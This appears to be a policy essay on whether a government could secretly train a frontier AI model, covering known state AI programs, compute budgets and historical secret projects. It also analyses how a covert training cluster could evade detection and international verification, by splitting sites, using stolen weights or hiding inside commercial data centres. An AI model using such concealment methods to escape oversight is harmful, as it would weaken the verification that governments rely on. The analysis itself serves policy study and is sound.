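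A rough calculation suggests that the unit's model was far from the frontier if it was trained from scratch. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations per weight per token. If the model had 70 billion weights and each Arabic word made two tokens, training would have taken 6 × 70 billion × 200 billion, or about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 240 times as much. If the unit instead started from an existing model, the result could be much more capable, but most of its general ability would have come from whoever trained the original. The Israeli army has also since bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft, which suggests that its own model did not replace them.

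### The Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy could more plausibly build a frontier model than the CIA or the Air Force could. It runs 17 national laboratories, several of which have some of the world's largest scientific supercomputers, and its staff are used to secret work because the department maintains the country's nuclear weapons.

*Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026), a set of slides on the department's AI program, puts the department's supercomputers at more than 4 zettaFLOPS in total, on about 230 megawatts of power. A zettaFLOPS is 10²¹ operations per second. The slides count operations at low precision, which AI can use but many scientific simulations cannot. Nvidia advertises up to about 4 × 10¹⁵ of these per second for one H100 chip, so the total would equal about a million H100s. But an H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling,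 so 230 megawatts would run only about 160,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, and their makers quote speeds at even lower precision, so the department's computers are probably equivalent to somewhere between 160,000 and a million H100s. OpenAI alone was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million in December 2025. The department's machines are also spread over several laboratories, where scientists need them for other work.

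For everyday use, the laboratories run other organisations' models. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, offers its staff published models from Meta, Mistral and OpenAI. In one part of its network, two of these models share four Nvidia A100 chips, a type from 2020. Jefferson Lab, a physics laboratory, also uses four A100s for its service, which has a similar list of models. The laboratories also train some models themselves, such as Argonne National Laboratory's AuroraGPT for science.

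The Department of Energy's largest AI effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to speed up research by linking the laboratories' supercomputers, instruments and datasets to AI. A month later, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed agreements to take part, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*. FedScoop reported that these were memorandums of understanding rather than contracts.

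Researchers reach the companies' models through a "Model Access Gateway" on the Mission's platform, which the department first showed in July 2026. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* quotes the demonstration video: "Pick your model, generate a key and you are working". The platform adds the laboratories' datasets and simulation tools. Slides on the Mission also describe an "intelligence layer" trained with the laboratories' data, so the department plans some training, probably for science and on top of what companies provide.

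Companies contribute computing power too. In July the Department of Energy counted more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits, access to models, expertise and money. In October the White House announced that 11 companies were committing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia committed $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. The October total may include some of the July commitments. Companies tend to value credits at what customers would pay, which can be well above what the computing costs them.

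The federal share looks larger. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) covers commitments from more than 15 agencies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 alone, and the agencies are dividing their money among many purposes. The National Science Foundation, for instance, is putting more than $400 million into 20 test beds for experiments, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). The Defense Department expected to contribute over $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the year after.

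Most of the Mission's research awards are small. The first 278 shared $250 million, an average of about $900,000, and the largest was a three-year nuclear energy project worth $60 million. By October 2026 there were 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super Intelligence" in the title seems to be the administration's new name for AI, not a claim to have a superhuman model. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its director, Darío Gil, pushed back on claims that his office was diverting research funds to the Mission.

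If the companies pulled out, the laboratories would keep their supercomputers and any published models they had downloaded, but they would lose the newest commercial models. The Mission is publicly known to include classified AI work, but the size of that work is not public, which makes it harder to judge. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for warheads, is to focus on classified AI development and "advanced model capabilities", according to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026).

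### Narrow leads and general leads

Unit 8200 may have the world's best model for spoken Palestinian Arabic, and the NRO may have the best software for directing satellites. These would be narrow leads, each in one kind of task. A secret frontier model would need something close to a general lead, which means being ahead across most tasks, including ones nobody specially prepared the model for.

Secret data can give an agency a narrow lead because a language model learns by predicting its training text, and improves most at whatever that text contains. If companies have almost no transcripts of a dialect, an agency with millions can overtake them in that dialect. The same transcripts add little to the model's ability in mathematics, programming or biology, where companies already train on enormous amounts of text.

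Suppose a model's avoidable error in a field is inversely proportional to the amount of relevant text raised to the power 0.3, roughly the pattern researchers have found for language models in general. Suppose also, using invented amounts, that a company has 15 trillion tokens, including 1 billion of spoken Arabic, and an agency has all of these plus 200 billion tokens of intercepted spoken Arabic. The agency has 201 times as much spoken Arabic, so its avoidable error in that field is about 80% lower (201 to the power −0.3 is about 0.2). Its total text is only 1.3% larger, so its avoidable error across all fields is about 0.4% lower.

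The calculation overstates the narrow lead, because a model that has learned standard Arabic needs less text to learn a dialect. But it also favors the agency by assuming the agency has all the company's data and ignoring the cost of training on it.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government, had the pictures but still needed people to label them and outside help to build a model. In December 2023 it asked for proposals for a new type of model that could extract precise geographical information from its imagery. Its director of innovation told Bajak that existing models "don't understand the basics of geography" and that the government had modelled and labelled only about 3% of the planet.

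A large signals intelligence agency like the NSA may have far bigger archives than Unit 8200, perhaps big enough to matter for general capability, but their content would still be a problem. Private calls and messages are mostly about everyday life, so they would teach a model a lot about slang and social ties but much less about proofs or software. Intercepts from other AI developers would be more useful. Stolen research or weights could quickly raise a model's general capability, though only to about the level those developers had already reached. To get ahead of them, the agency would need its own experiments and the computing power of a frontier program.

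### Systems that nobody has disclosed

This list can include only disclosed systems, and agencies choose most of what they disclose. Bajak found that intelligence agencies were conducting most of their generative AI experiments in secret. Fortune (2024) reported that when an interviewer asked Mulchandani whether Osiris was the only large language model in use across the CIA, he replied, "That's the only one we have disclosed publicly." He also would not tell Bajak whether the CIA was using generative AI for anything major on classified networks.

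Osiris and NIPRGPT were hard to hide because they had thousands of users, and fairly harmless to announce because they handled unclassified data. Like the Pentagon's purchases for ordinary users, they are weak evidence about the most secret work. The Unit 8200 model is more informative because the project was not meant to be public. It became known through a little-noticed lecture and sources who spoke to journalists. Unit 8200 is one of the world's best-known signals intelligence units, and it had plenty of data but lacked engineers until company employees came to serve in uniform. However, Israel is a small country, and the United States could hire more people.

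Known training for US defence customers is also small in scale. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a university-affiliated defence research centre, has built a reusable process for training language models that government agencies could adapt. Its central model has two billion weights, according to Open Source For You's *Hugging Face Open Source Stack Fuels Johns Hopkins APL’s Defence AI Push* (2026). By comparison, one of the published models that Livermore offers its staff has 70 billion.

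The public cases therefore suggest that government teams lack the skill and scale for frontier training, but they do not show that a secret program would be discovered quickly. Sentient was under way by the early 2010s, but the NRO did not release these papers until 2019, and the type of model Sentient uses is still secret.

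## Could a government hide a program that matches the leading companies?

A government can keep software secret for a long time, as the NRO did with the details of Sentient. A program to match the leading AI companies would also need chips, buildings, power lines and a large staff. These are harder to hide than software, and how much harder depends on how much of each the program needs.

### What a frontier program consumes

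As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A secret program that wanted to complete a run of this size in 100 days would need roughly 145,000 chips:

1. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, long the usual choice for training.
2. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. At 40% utilisation, each one completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.
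3. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so each chip completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations.
4. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by this number gives about 145,000 chips.
5. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they draw about 200 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the typical capital cost of an AI data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, so this one would cost about $6 billion. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, 100 days of electricity would cost only about $34 million.

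Meta has a data centre of about this size at Eagle Mountain, Utah. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* estimates that it has the computing power of 151,000 H100s, uses 133 megawatts for its computing equipment and cost $5.0 billion.

Other assumptions would give a smaller site. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit arithmetic, which makes an H100 about twice as fast. If utilisation stayed the same and the program could wait 200 days, it would need 36,000 chips and 50 megawatts.

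A secret program would also need computing for experiments, which brings the requirement back up. If the final training run used a tenth of the program's computing, roughly OpenAI's share in 2024, and the program spread its work evenly over a year, it would need about 400,000 chips, 560 megawatts of power and $17 billion. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, it would need about 176,000 chips. These estimates are approximate because the companies' shares measure spending rather than computation.

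Keeping up with the leaders year after year would take more computing power. By December 2025, the half of OpenAI's computing that went into research and development was equivalent to some 850,000 H100s, which would cost about $28 billion at Eagle Mountain's price per unit of computing power. There is no public estimate of the training compute for the closed models of 2026, but they probably took more than Grok 4, so a program to match them would probably exceed these figures.

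A secret program would also need skilled people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hundreds to thousands of experts have the skills to contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication. The program would have to hire some of them away from companies that pay far more than the civil service, or train people who had never worked on a frontier model. A contractor could offer higher salaries, but others in the industry could still notice the departures, because many of the leading researchers know each other.

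### What the United States could afford

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). The US government requested about $115 billion for all its intelligence programs in fiscal 2026, and the Pentagon requested about $179 billion for research, development and testing. These two budgets overlap, since most intelligence money passes through the Pentagon, but even their full sum is less than half of what the four companies planned to spend.

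This comparison understates what the government could afford, because much of the companies' spending is on data centres for serving customers, which a secret program would not need. The United States could pay the $28 billion for matching OpenAI's research computing, which is about a quarter of its annual intelligence budget, or about 8% a year if spread over three years. The government publishes only totals for its intelligence spending, so the budget could include the program without naming it, though an agency would have to cut other work or ask Congress for more money. Few other governments have intelligence budgets near this size.

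By 2026, a government could no longer expect to far outspend the leading AI companies. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) considered a state "sprint" to human-level AI on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Each of these took about 0.4% of US economic output at its peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year when they wrote. They thought of a sprint as having ten to a hundred times the resources of existing AI projects, which would put it beyond private means. No AI developer then had even a few billion dollars a year, but by 2026 several companies each had capital budgets of more than $80 billion.

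### The chip shortage at US intelligence agencies

In May 2026, US intelligence agencies were short of the chips they needed just to run the newest commercial models. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times story carried by the Philadelphia Inquirer, cited current and former US officials in reporting that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request to buy more computing. The request was partly for facilities that could support Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip", which needs a lot of power and special liquid cooling. Congress still had to approve the money, but the administration was redirecting $800 million for faster purchases.

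The shortage had kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. The agencies run most of their classified AI on Amazon's cloud, in data centres with stricter security that are physically separate from its commercial ones. The agencies had not set aside enough money in earlier years to build suitable facilities. Even if the money came at once, they would face a long delay, because Amazon could not just reassign a commercial building to secret work.

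The NSA kept using Anthropic's Mythos partly because it can run on the previous generation of chips, though it runs better on the new ones. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the agency to continue despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic, and officials were finalising a classified contract for the model.

The White House declined to discuss the shortage. Its spokesman, Steven Cheung, complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims" and said that the United States was leading the world in technology. He did not specifically deny that the agencies were short of chips. The account depends on unnamed officials, some of whom may have wanted to support the funding request.

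If the account is right, it is stronger evidence against a secret frontier program than the Pentagon's purchases for ordinary users are, because it concerns the agencies most likely to run such a program. Serving 100,000 heavy users might take about 9,000 H100s, or 6% of the 145,000 in the example. An agency that already had a secret training cluster could have solved much of its problem by lending out a small part of the cluster.

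It might have refused to protect the secret, and a special access program could have chips that the officials who spoke to the newspaper did not know about. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the cost of a single commercial site with the computing power of 199,000 H100s at $9 billion. If the agencies had to make a special request for that much, a hidden program several times larger would probably have strained their budgets too. The request was also supposed to be secret, but newspapers reported it before Congress approved it.

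### Signs that outsiders could notice

A large data centre is hard to hide mainly because it has to get rid of heat. Analysts at Epoch AI look in satellite images for cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. They then estimate the site's power from the number and size of its cooling fans. At one of Google's buildings in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit document implied. At Eagle Mountain, blurred fans and parked cars suggested that two buildings were in operation.

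It is much harder to tell from the images who is using the chips. The Omaha entry lists Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, as the user but marks this as "speculative". Companies often keep their rental arrangements secret, and a government could do the same. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range from 30% to 79%. The rest is mostly not secret, but the project concentrates on large sites and on the United States, so it leaves out many smaller data centres elsewhere.

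An electricity company would notice a new customer drawing 200 megawatts day and night, but might not know what the power was for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads. Some cryptocurrency mines in the US use up to 500 megawatts. A government could order the electricity company to keep quiet or build its own power station, though a new station would be visible from above.

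Chip sales leave another trail because few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they use. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data to trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

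A million untraced chips would be enough for the 145,000-chip example and perhaps for a program on OpenAI's scale, so sales records alone do not rule out a hidden program. But a program on OpenAI's scale would have had to collect most of the world's untraced chips. Sales records are less useful for ruling out a US program than a rival's, because a chip that Amazon owns counts as traced even if Amazon installed it in a classified data centre. US intelligence agencies rent much of their computing this way, so their chips may not be among the missing million.

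Chip smuggling into China, which cannot legally buy the best US chips, shows how much hardware can move unofficially. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that smugglers brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The chips went to many buyers, so they are not one hidden cluster. Outsiders were also able to estimate the size of the trade. OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* reports that US authorities have put location trackers in some shipments of AI servers.

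Officials do not always detect large projects in time. In *China's ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*, Bloomberg reported that Chinese company filings described plans to concentrate a large number of restricted Nvidia chips in Xinjiang, in western China. Bloomberg asked more than a dozen people who knew about US smuggling investigations or the Chinese black market. None had heard of the plan, and they doubted that China could secretly obtain so many chips. Reporters discovered the plan because the companies had described it in ordinary filings, which a classified program might avoid.

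Staff could also expose a program. Suppose 2,000 people know enough to reveal it, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of doing so, on purpose or by accident. The chance that nobody reveals it in five years is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%. If each person's yearly chance is 1 in 1,000, the chance of five years without a leak is almost zero. Both rates are invented, and nobody knows the real one. Some large programs have stayed hidden for years, so a very low rate is possible when staff are loyal and most know only their own part of the work.

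Levin and Maas expected a secret American or Chinese sprint to cause at least persistent rumours, because AI researchers are relatively open with each other. In 2020 they found no credible people voicing this suspicion. They also suggested watching for changes in government behaviour, such as sudden, unexplained investment in companies or a more nationalistic AI policy. By 2026 both signs had become harder to interpret, because governments were openly treating AI as a strategic industry.

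#### Flyorov and the missing papers

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov worked out from scientific journals that other countries were probably developing an atomic bomb. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. To see how foreign scientists had responded, he looked through recent journals in a university library in Voronezh, but found no response. Articles on nuclear fission had almost disappeared from American and British journals, and so had the names of the physicists who had worked on it. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

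Flyorov was right. American physicists had begun withholding fission papers in 1940, and the Manhattan Project began in 1942. But Soviet spies had already obtained information about British plans, so his letter was not the Soviet government's only source, and historians disagree about how much it mattered.

Flyorov's method depended on physicists suddenly ceasing to publish on fission, a subject they had been writing about eagerly, with no commercial reason to stop. The leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret from competitors, and a researcher who stops publishing has most likely joined one of them. Missing papers are therefore weaker evidence of a government program in AI than they were in nuclear physics. It would be more suspicious if several well-known researchers left the companies at about the same time, stopped publishing and did not turn up at any known employer.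 Even then, outsiders would learn only that a program might exist, just as Flyorov couldn't tell from the journals how close the Americans were to a bomb.

### Estimates of how well concealment would work

Published estimates agree that detection gets much harder as a data centre gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how the visible signs change:

| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible signs | Can outsiders find it? |
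|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Very difficult |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Difficult |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant unusual for a building of its size | Mostly yes, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Much larger cooling plant and power supply | Difficult to hide, but they do not rule it out |

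The 10-megawatt boundary comes from one test of software that classifies satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. Nobody had tried to hide the data centres in the test. Koopmanschap and Barten have only a rough argument about deliberate concealment, and they acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to find more than public researchers can. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is slightly more optimistic about detection. It describes data centres with 100,000 chips as easy to find and those with 10,000 as probably fairly easy, but gives no firm answer for those with 1,000.

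On either estimate, the 145,000-chip example is in the size range that is hardest to conceal. A program could split the chips between 15 sites of just under 10,000 each, and developers are getting better at training over slower connections between distant sites. Each building would be less conspicuous, but the program would still have to buy the same number of chips, and guards, technicians and neighbours at any of the 15 sites could reveal the program.

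*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, sensors that measure power use and similar signals, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. It treats satellite images as a less reliable supplement, and it does not estimate the odds of finding a hidden data centre. The first three layers require hardware that developers have mostly not built or tested, and states would have to agree to install it. Without an agreement, outsiders have to rely mainly on intelligence, satellites and people willing to talk. The paper rates the effectiveness of whistleblowing as unclear because it depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

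The authors assume that a cheating state will choose the method of evasion least likely to be detected. A strong check on known data centres therefore helps little if a state can easily build another in secret.

The AI Futures Project gives more optimistic numbers in *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI together. Its forecasters estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They think a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox gives a similar figure and says that about 99% of AI-relevant computing is in large data centres that states could declare.

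The AI Futures Project gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. A project could stay hidden but fail because it had too few chips, so the estimate does not imply that outsiders would find nine out of ten hidden projects. The estimate assumes joint control of the chip supply, mutual inspections and a slower pace of public development, none of which existed in 2026. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty and disagreement among the forecasters about covert projects.

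These are estimates of whether anyone would find the program, and the public might not hear about it if someone did. A foreign intelligence service that photographed a secret American data centre might keep quiet to protect its sources. The lack of public evidence is therefore a weaker sign that no program exists than a lack of any evidence would be. A leak to journalists is still likely for something this large.

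### Cheaper algorithms

A program with better algorithms could do the same work with fewer chips. With a tenfold improvement, the program in the example would need about 14,500 chips and 20 megawatts, which would make it much easier to hide.

Publicly known improvements only help a secret program follow the leading companies. Suppose these improvements make training three times as efficient each year. A secret program with a tenth of a company's computing power could then reach the company's present level in about two years. By then, the company would have applied the same improvements to ten times as much computing power and would still be ahead.

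To lead, the program would need an important discovery that the companies had not made. In one of Levin and Maas's scenarios, a last theoretical breakthrough takes almost no resources to apply and suddenly makes existing hardware far more capable. A small team, secret or not, could make the breakthrough, and more money would do little to make it happen sooner. In a discussion of *AI 2040*, a commenter warned that the US and Chinese governments could both secretly run very powerful systems if they learned of such an efficient algorithm.

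The companies have a large advantage in finding algorithms because they have more researchers and more computing power for testing ideas. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the program would also have to test its discovery at a larger scale before relying on it. Another commenter in the discussion claimed that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, but gave no evidence for the number. If the claim is even roughly right, a program small enough to hide would rarely make such a discovery first. It could still do so in principle, and that possibility is the best argument that a small secret program could lead.

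### Stolen weights

Stealing a finished model avoids the cost of training it. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) investigated the security of US AI developers and data centres for the consultancy Gladstone AI. According to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they warned that existing weaknesses could doom an American superintelligence project from the start. They also noted that China makes many critical data centre components. A secret American program might therefore buy some of its equipment from China, even though it would most want to hide from China.

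A government with a copy of the weights needs only enough chips to run the model, and those could fit in a building that satellites would probably miss. If it stole an unreleased model, it would be ahead of the public but only level with the company. To keep up, it would have to steal each successor too, and risk getting caught each time.

An agency that also stole research from several competing companies might get ahead by combining their methods, since no single company would know all of them. The theft would save it some experiments, but it would still need a large program to test the combination and train a new model.

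### Open-weight models

A government can legally download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and train them further in secret. If this post-training took 9% as much computing as the 145,000-chip example, the same proportion as for Olmo 3's reasoning version, it would need about 13,000 chips running for 100 days and drawing about 18 megawatts. A government could plausibly hide an operation of that size, though matching a frontier developer's post-training might take considerably more computing.

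Starting from open models lets a program follow the frontier at a distance, because the best open models have trailed the best closed ones. The program could also take the lead in a narrow area, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's software. To lead more generally, its post-training would have to make up for a weaker starting model while companies also improved their methods. If a developer published the weights of the world's best model, the gap would disappear, but every other organisation would get the same starting point.

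### Secret work in a commercial data centre

A government could avoid building a suspicious data centre by using one that already has a known owner and purpose. Levin and Maas suggested that a secret sprint could involve hidden support for companies, with work spread over many places. Satellite images would show an ordinary commercial site, the power company would have an ordinary customer, and the chips would belong to a known buyer. The 145,000 chips in the example would provide less than a tenth of the computing power that OpenAI used in December 2025.

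Keeping the secret would then depend on the company. Its managers would know that a large block of chips was unavailable to paying customers, and its engineers would see how heavily someone was using it. A cover story could attribute the use to a confidential client. But intelligence agencies normally require a level of secrecy at which the work has to run in separate facilities, and the chip shortage shows how slowly those facilities can get new hardware. The agency would have to wait for a classified building or accept weaker security.

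Only this workaround supplies frontier-scale computing, so it could support a program that leads. Chips alone would only put the government's team on the same footing as the company's. To get ahead, it would need the company's best researchers and methods, or better ones of its own. The most likely way to get those is to pay a frontier developer to train the model in secret. Company staff would then have built the most capable model, even if only the government could use it.

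## When have secret government programs led commercial ones?

Governments have secretly led the outside world in several technologies, sometimes by decades, and people who suspect a hidden AI model can cite these cases as precedents. In most of them, though, no company was trying to build the same thing. Some programs also stayed hidden from the public for a generation even though a rival state caught up with them or stole their results within a few years.

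### The Manhattan Project

The US Army took charge of the American atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942. It tested a bomb on 16 July 1945, and the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later. The project cost about $2 billion, employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak and built towns for them. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, so the American lead lasted about four years.

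The secrecy began with scientists who feared that Nazi Germany would use their research to make a bomb. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), physicists started withholding results before any general or security officer asked them to. The government later supplied the money and facilities they needed and demanded secrecy in return.

Most of the Manhattan Project's workers did not know what they were making. Officials briefed a few congressional leaders in 1944 to keep the money coming. Harry Truman, who was vice president until April 1945, received a full briefing only after he had been president for almost two weeks.

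Soviet intelligence knew far more about the atomic bomb project than Truman had as vice president. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, each gave Soviet agents details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of it. When Truman hinted to Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that he had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project.

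A classified AI program could be in the same position as the Manhattan Project, with most of Congress unaware of it and a rival well informed. Espionage would probably shorten its lead by even more, because a rival that stole the model's weights would have the finished product. Soviet scientists had the bomb's design but still needed uranium, reactors and four years of work.

### Secret cryptography in the 1970s

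For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this step. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a different key that decrypts it.

James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had the idea for public-key encryption in 1969, according to Pessimists Archive's *The UK Invented Modern Encryption, then Kept it Secret*. He got it from a 1940s Bell Labs paper on securing telephone calls, which described a system where the receiver adds noise to the line and then subtracts it from what arrives. An eavesdropper hears only noise, and the sender needs no key. In 1970 Ellis showed that something similar was possible for digital messages, though he had no practical method.

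James Ellis's colleagues found two methods of nonsecret encryption. In 1973 Clifford Cocks based a system on large prime numbers, which are easy to multiply together but very hard to recover from their product. Malcolm Williamson invented another method in 1974. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* and most other accounts divide the credit this way, but the NSA's *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson* credits Ellis with the 1973 system.

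Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977, three researchers at MIT announced RSA, which closely resembles Cocks's method. GCHQ had therefore led by about six years on the concept, four on Cocks's method and nearly three on Williamson's.

GCHQ kept its work secret for two decades after losing its lead. In December 1997 it put online the first of six internal papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, and Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention. GCHQ had told the NSA about the work, but neither agency made much use of it in the 1970s, when computers were slow and scarce. Although GCHQ had the idea first, civilians built nearly everything that came of it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic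 Iconoclast* acknowledges that the published version became part of most everyday internet security.

#### Differential cryptanalysis

The other famous cryptographic secret of the period came from a company. In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to protect messages between cash machines and a central computer. IBM's answer became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that he and the other designers had known by 1974 about a powerful way of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. It works roughly as follows:

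1. The attacker chooses two messages that differ in a known way and gets the target machine to encrypt both.
2. At each stage, the cipher combines the data with part of the key by the XOR operation, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Because the key is the same for both messages, it cancels out of the difference between them: (a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.
3. The cipher then looks up new values in fixed tables. Some differences going into a table produce a particular difference coming out more often than others, so the attacker can predict a likely pattern through all 16 rounds of the cipher.
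4. If the encrypted messages differ as predicted, the attacker can deduce bits of the key.

IBM chose the tables to make such predictions fail. For any input difference, no single output difference could occur for more than a quarter of the possible pairs. A prediction must hold across many tables, so its chance of success is tiny. The best attack Coppersmith discusses would require the target machine to encrypt about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ messages chosen by the attacker, which he considers infeasible.

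After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the reasons for the Data Encryption Standard's design secret. They would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a technique that would have worked against many other ciphers, and the United States wanted to keep its advantage. IBM discovered the technique and the NSA asked it to stay silent, according to the journalist Steven Levy, whose account is cited in a copy of an encyclopedia article on the digital library SolarSPELL. Two Israeli researchers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, rediscovered the technique and published it around 1990. Their book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, mentions in a late note that IBM's Don Coppersmith had just told them IBM already knew about it.

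IBM and the NSA had therefore been about 16 years ahead of open research, but only in one technique. In 1993 the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published a different attack, linear cryptanalysis. DES resists this attack less well, so its designers probably had not known about it.

The equivalent in AI would be a frontier developer that discovers an important method and agrees to a government request to keep it secret. The government would also know the method, without having a research program of its own.

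### Stealth aircraft and reconnaissance satellites

The longest secret leads were in military hardware. In 1974, the Pentagon began funding studies of aircraft that radar could barely detect. Lockheed, a private contractor, first flew a small demonstrator in December 1977 and the F-117 attack aircraft in 1981. The F-117 entered service in 1983, but the Air Force did not acknowledge the aircraft until November 1988. No other country put a stealth combat aircraft of its own design into service until 2017, when China introduced the J-20, about 34 years after the F-117.

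Secrecy explains only part of the US government's lead in stealth aircraft. The US defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced in 1980 that the United States had developed stealth technology. Lockheed's engineers had calculated radar reflections with the help of a method that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in 1962. Soviet designers had access to the theory, but the United States turned it into an aircraft first. Lockheed needed the government's permission to sell such an aircraft to anyone, and there was no demand for one from airlines.

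The US government's lead over companies in reconnaissance satellites was about as long, but its lead over the Soviet Union was short. The CIA and the Air Force started the Corona program in 1958 and disguised its launches as scientific flights. They recovered their first film from orbit in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had its own working spy satellite by 1962.

By the mid-1960s, American Gambit satellites could show objects about a metre across. Companies did not sell satellite pictures that sharp until 1999, partly because the US government did not allow them to sell such detailed images until 1994. The government acknowledged the National Reconnaissance Office in 1992, 31 years after setting it up, and declassified the Corona spy satellite program in 1995.

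### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union hid a very large biological weapons program even though it had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but had no provision for routine inspections. Around 1973 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Much of its work was on weapons, and it eventually employed about 30,000 people.

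Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons program. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. But outsiders learned the program's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program had existed.

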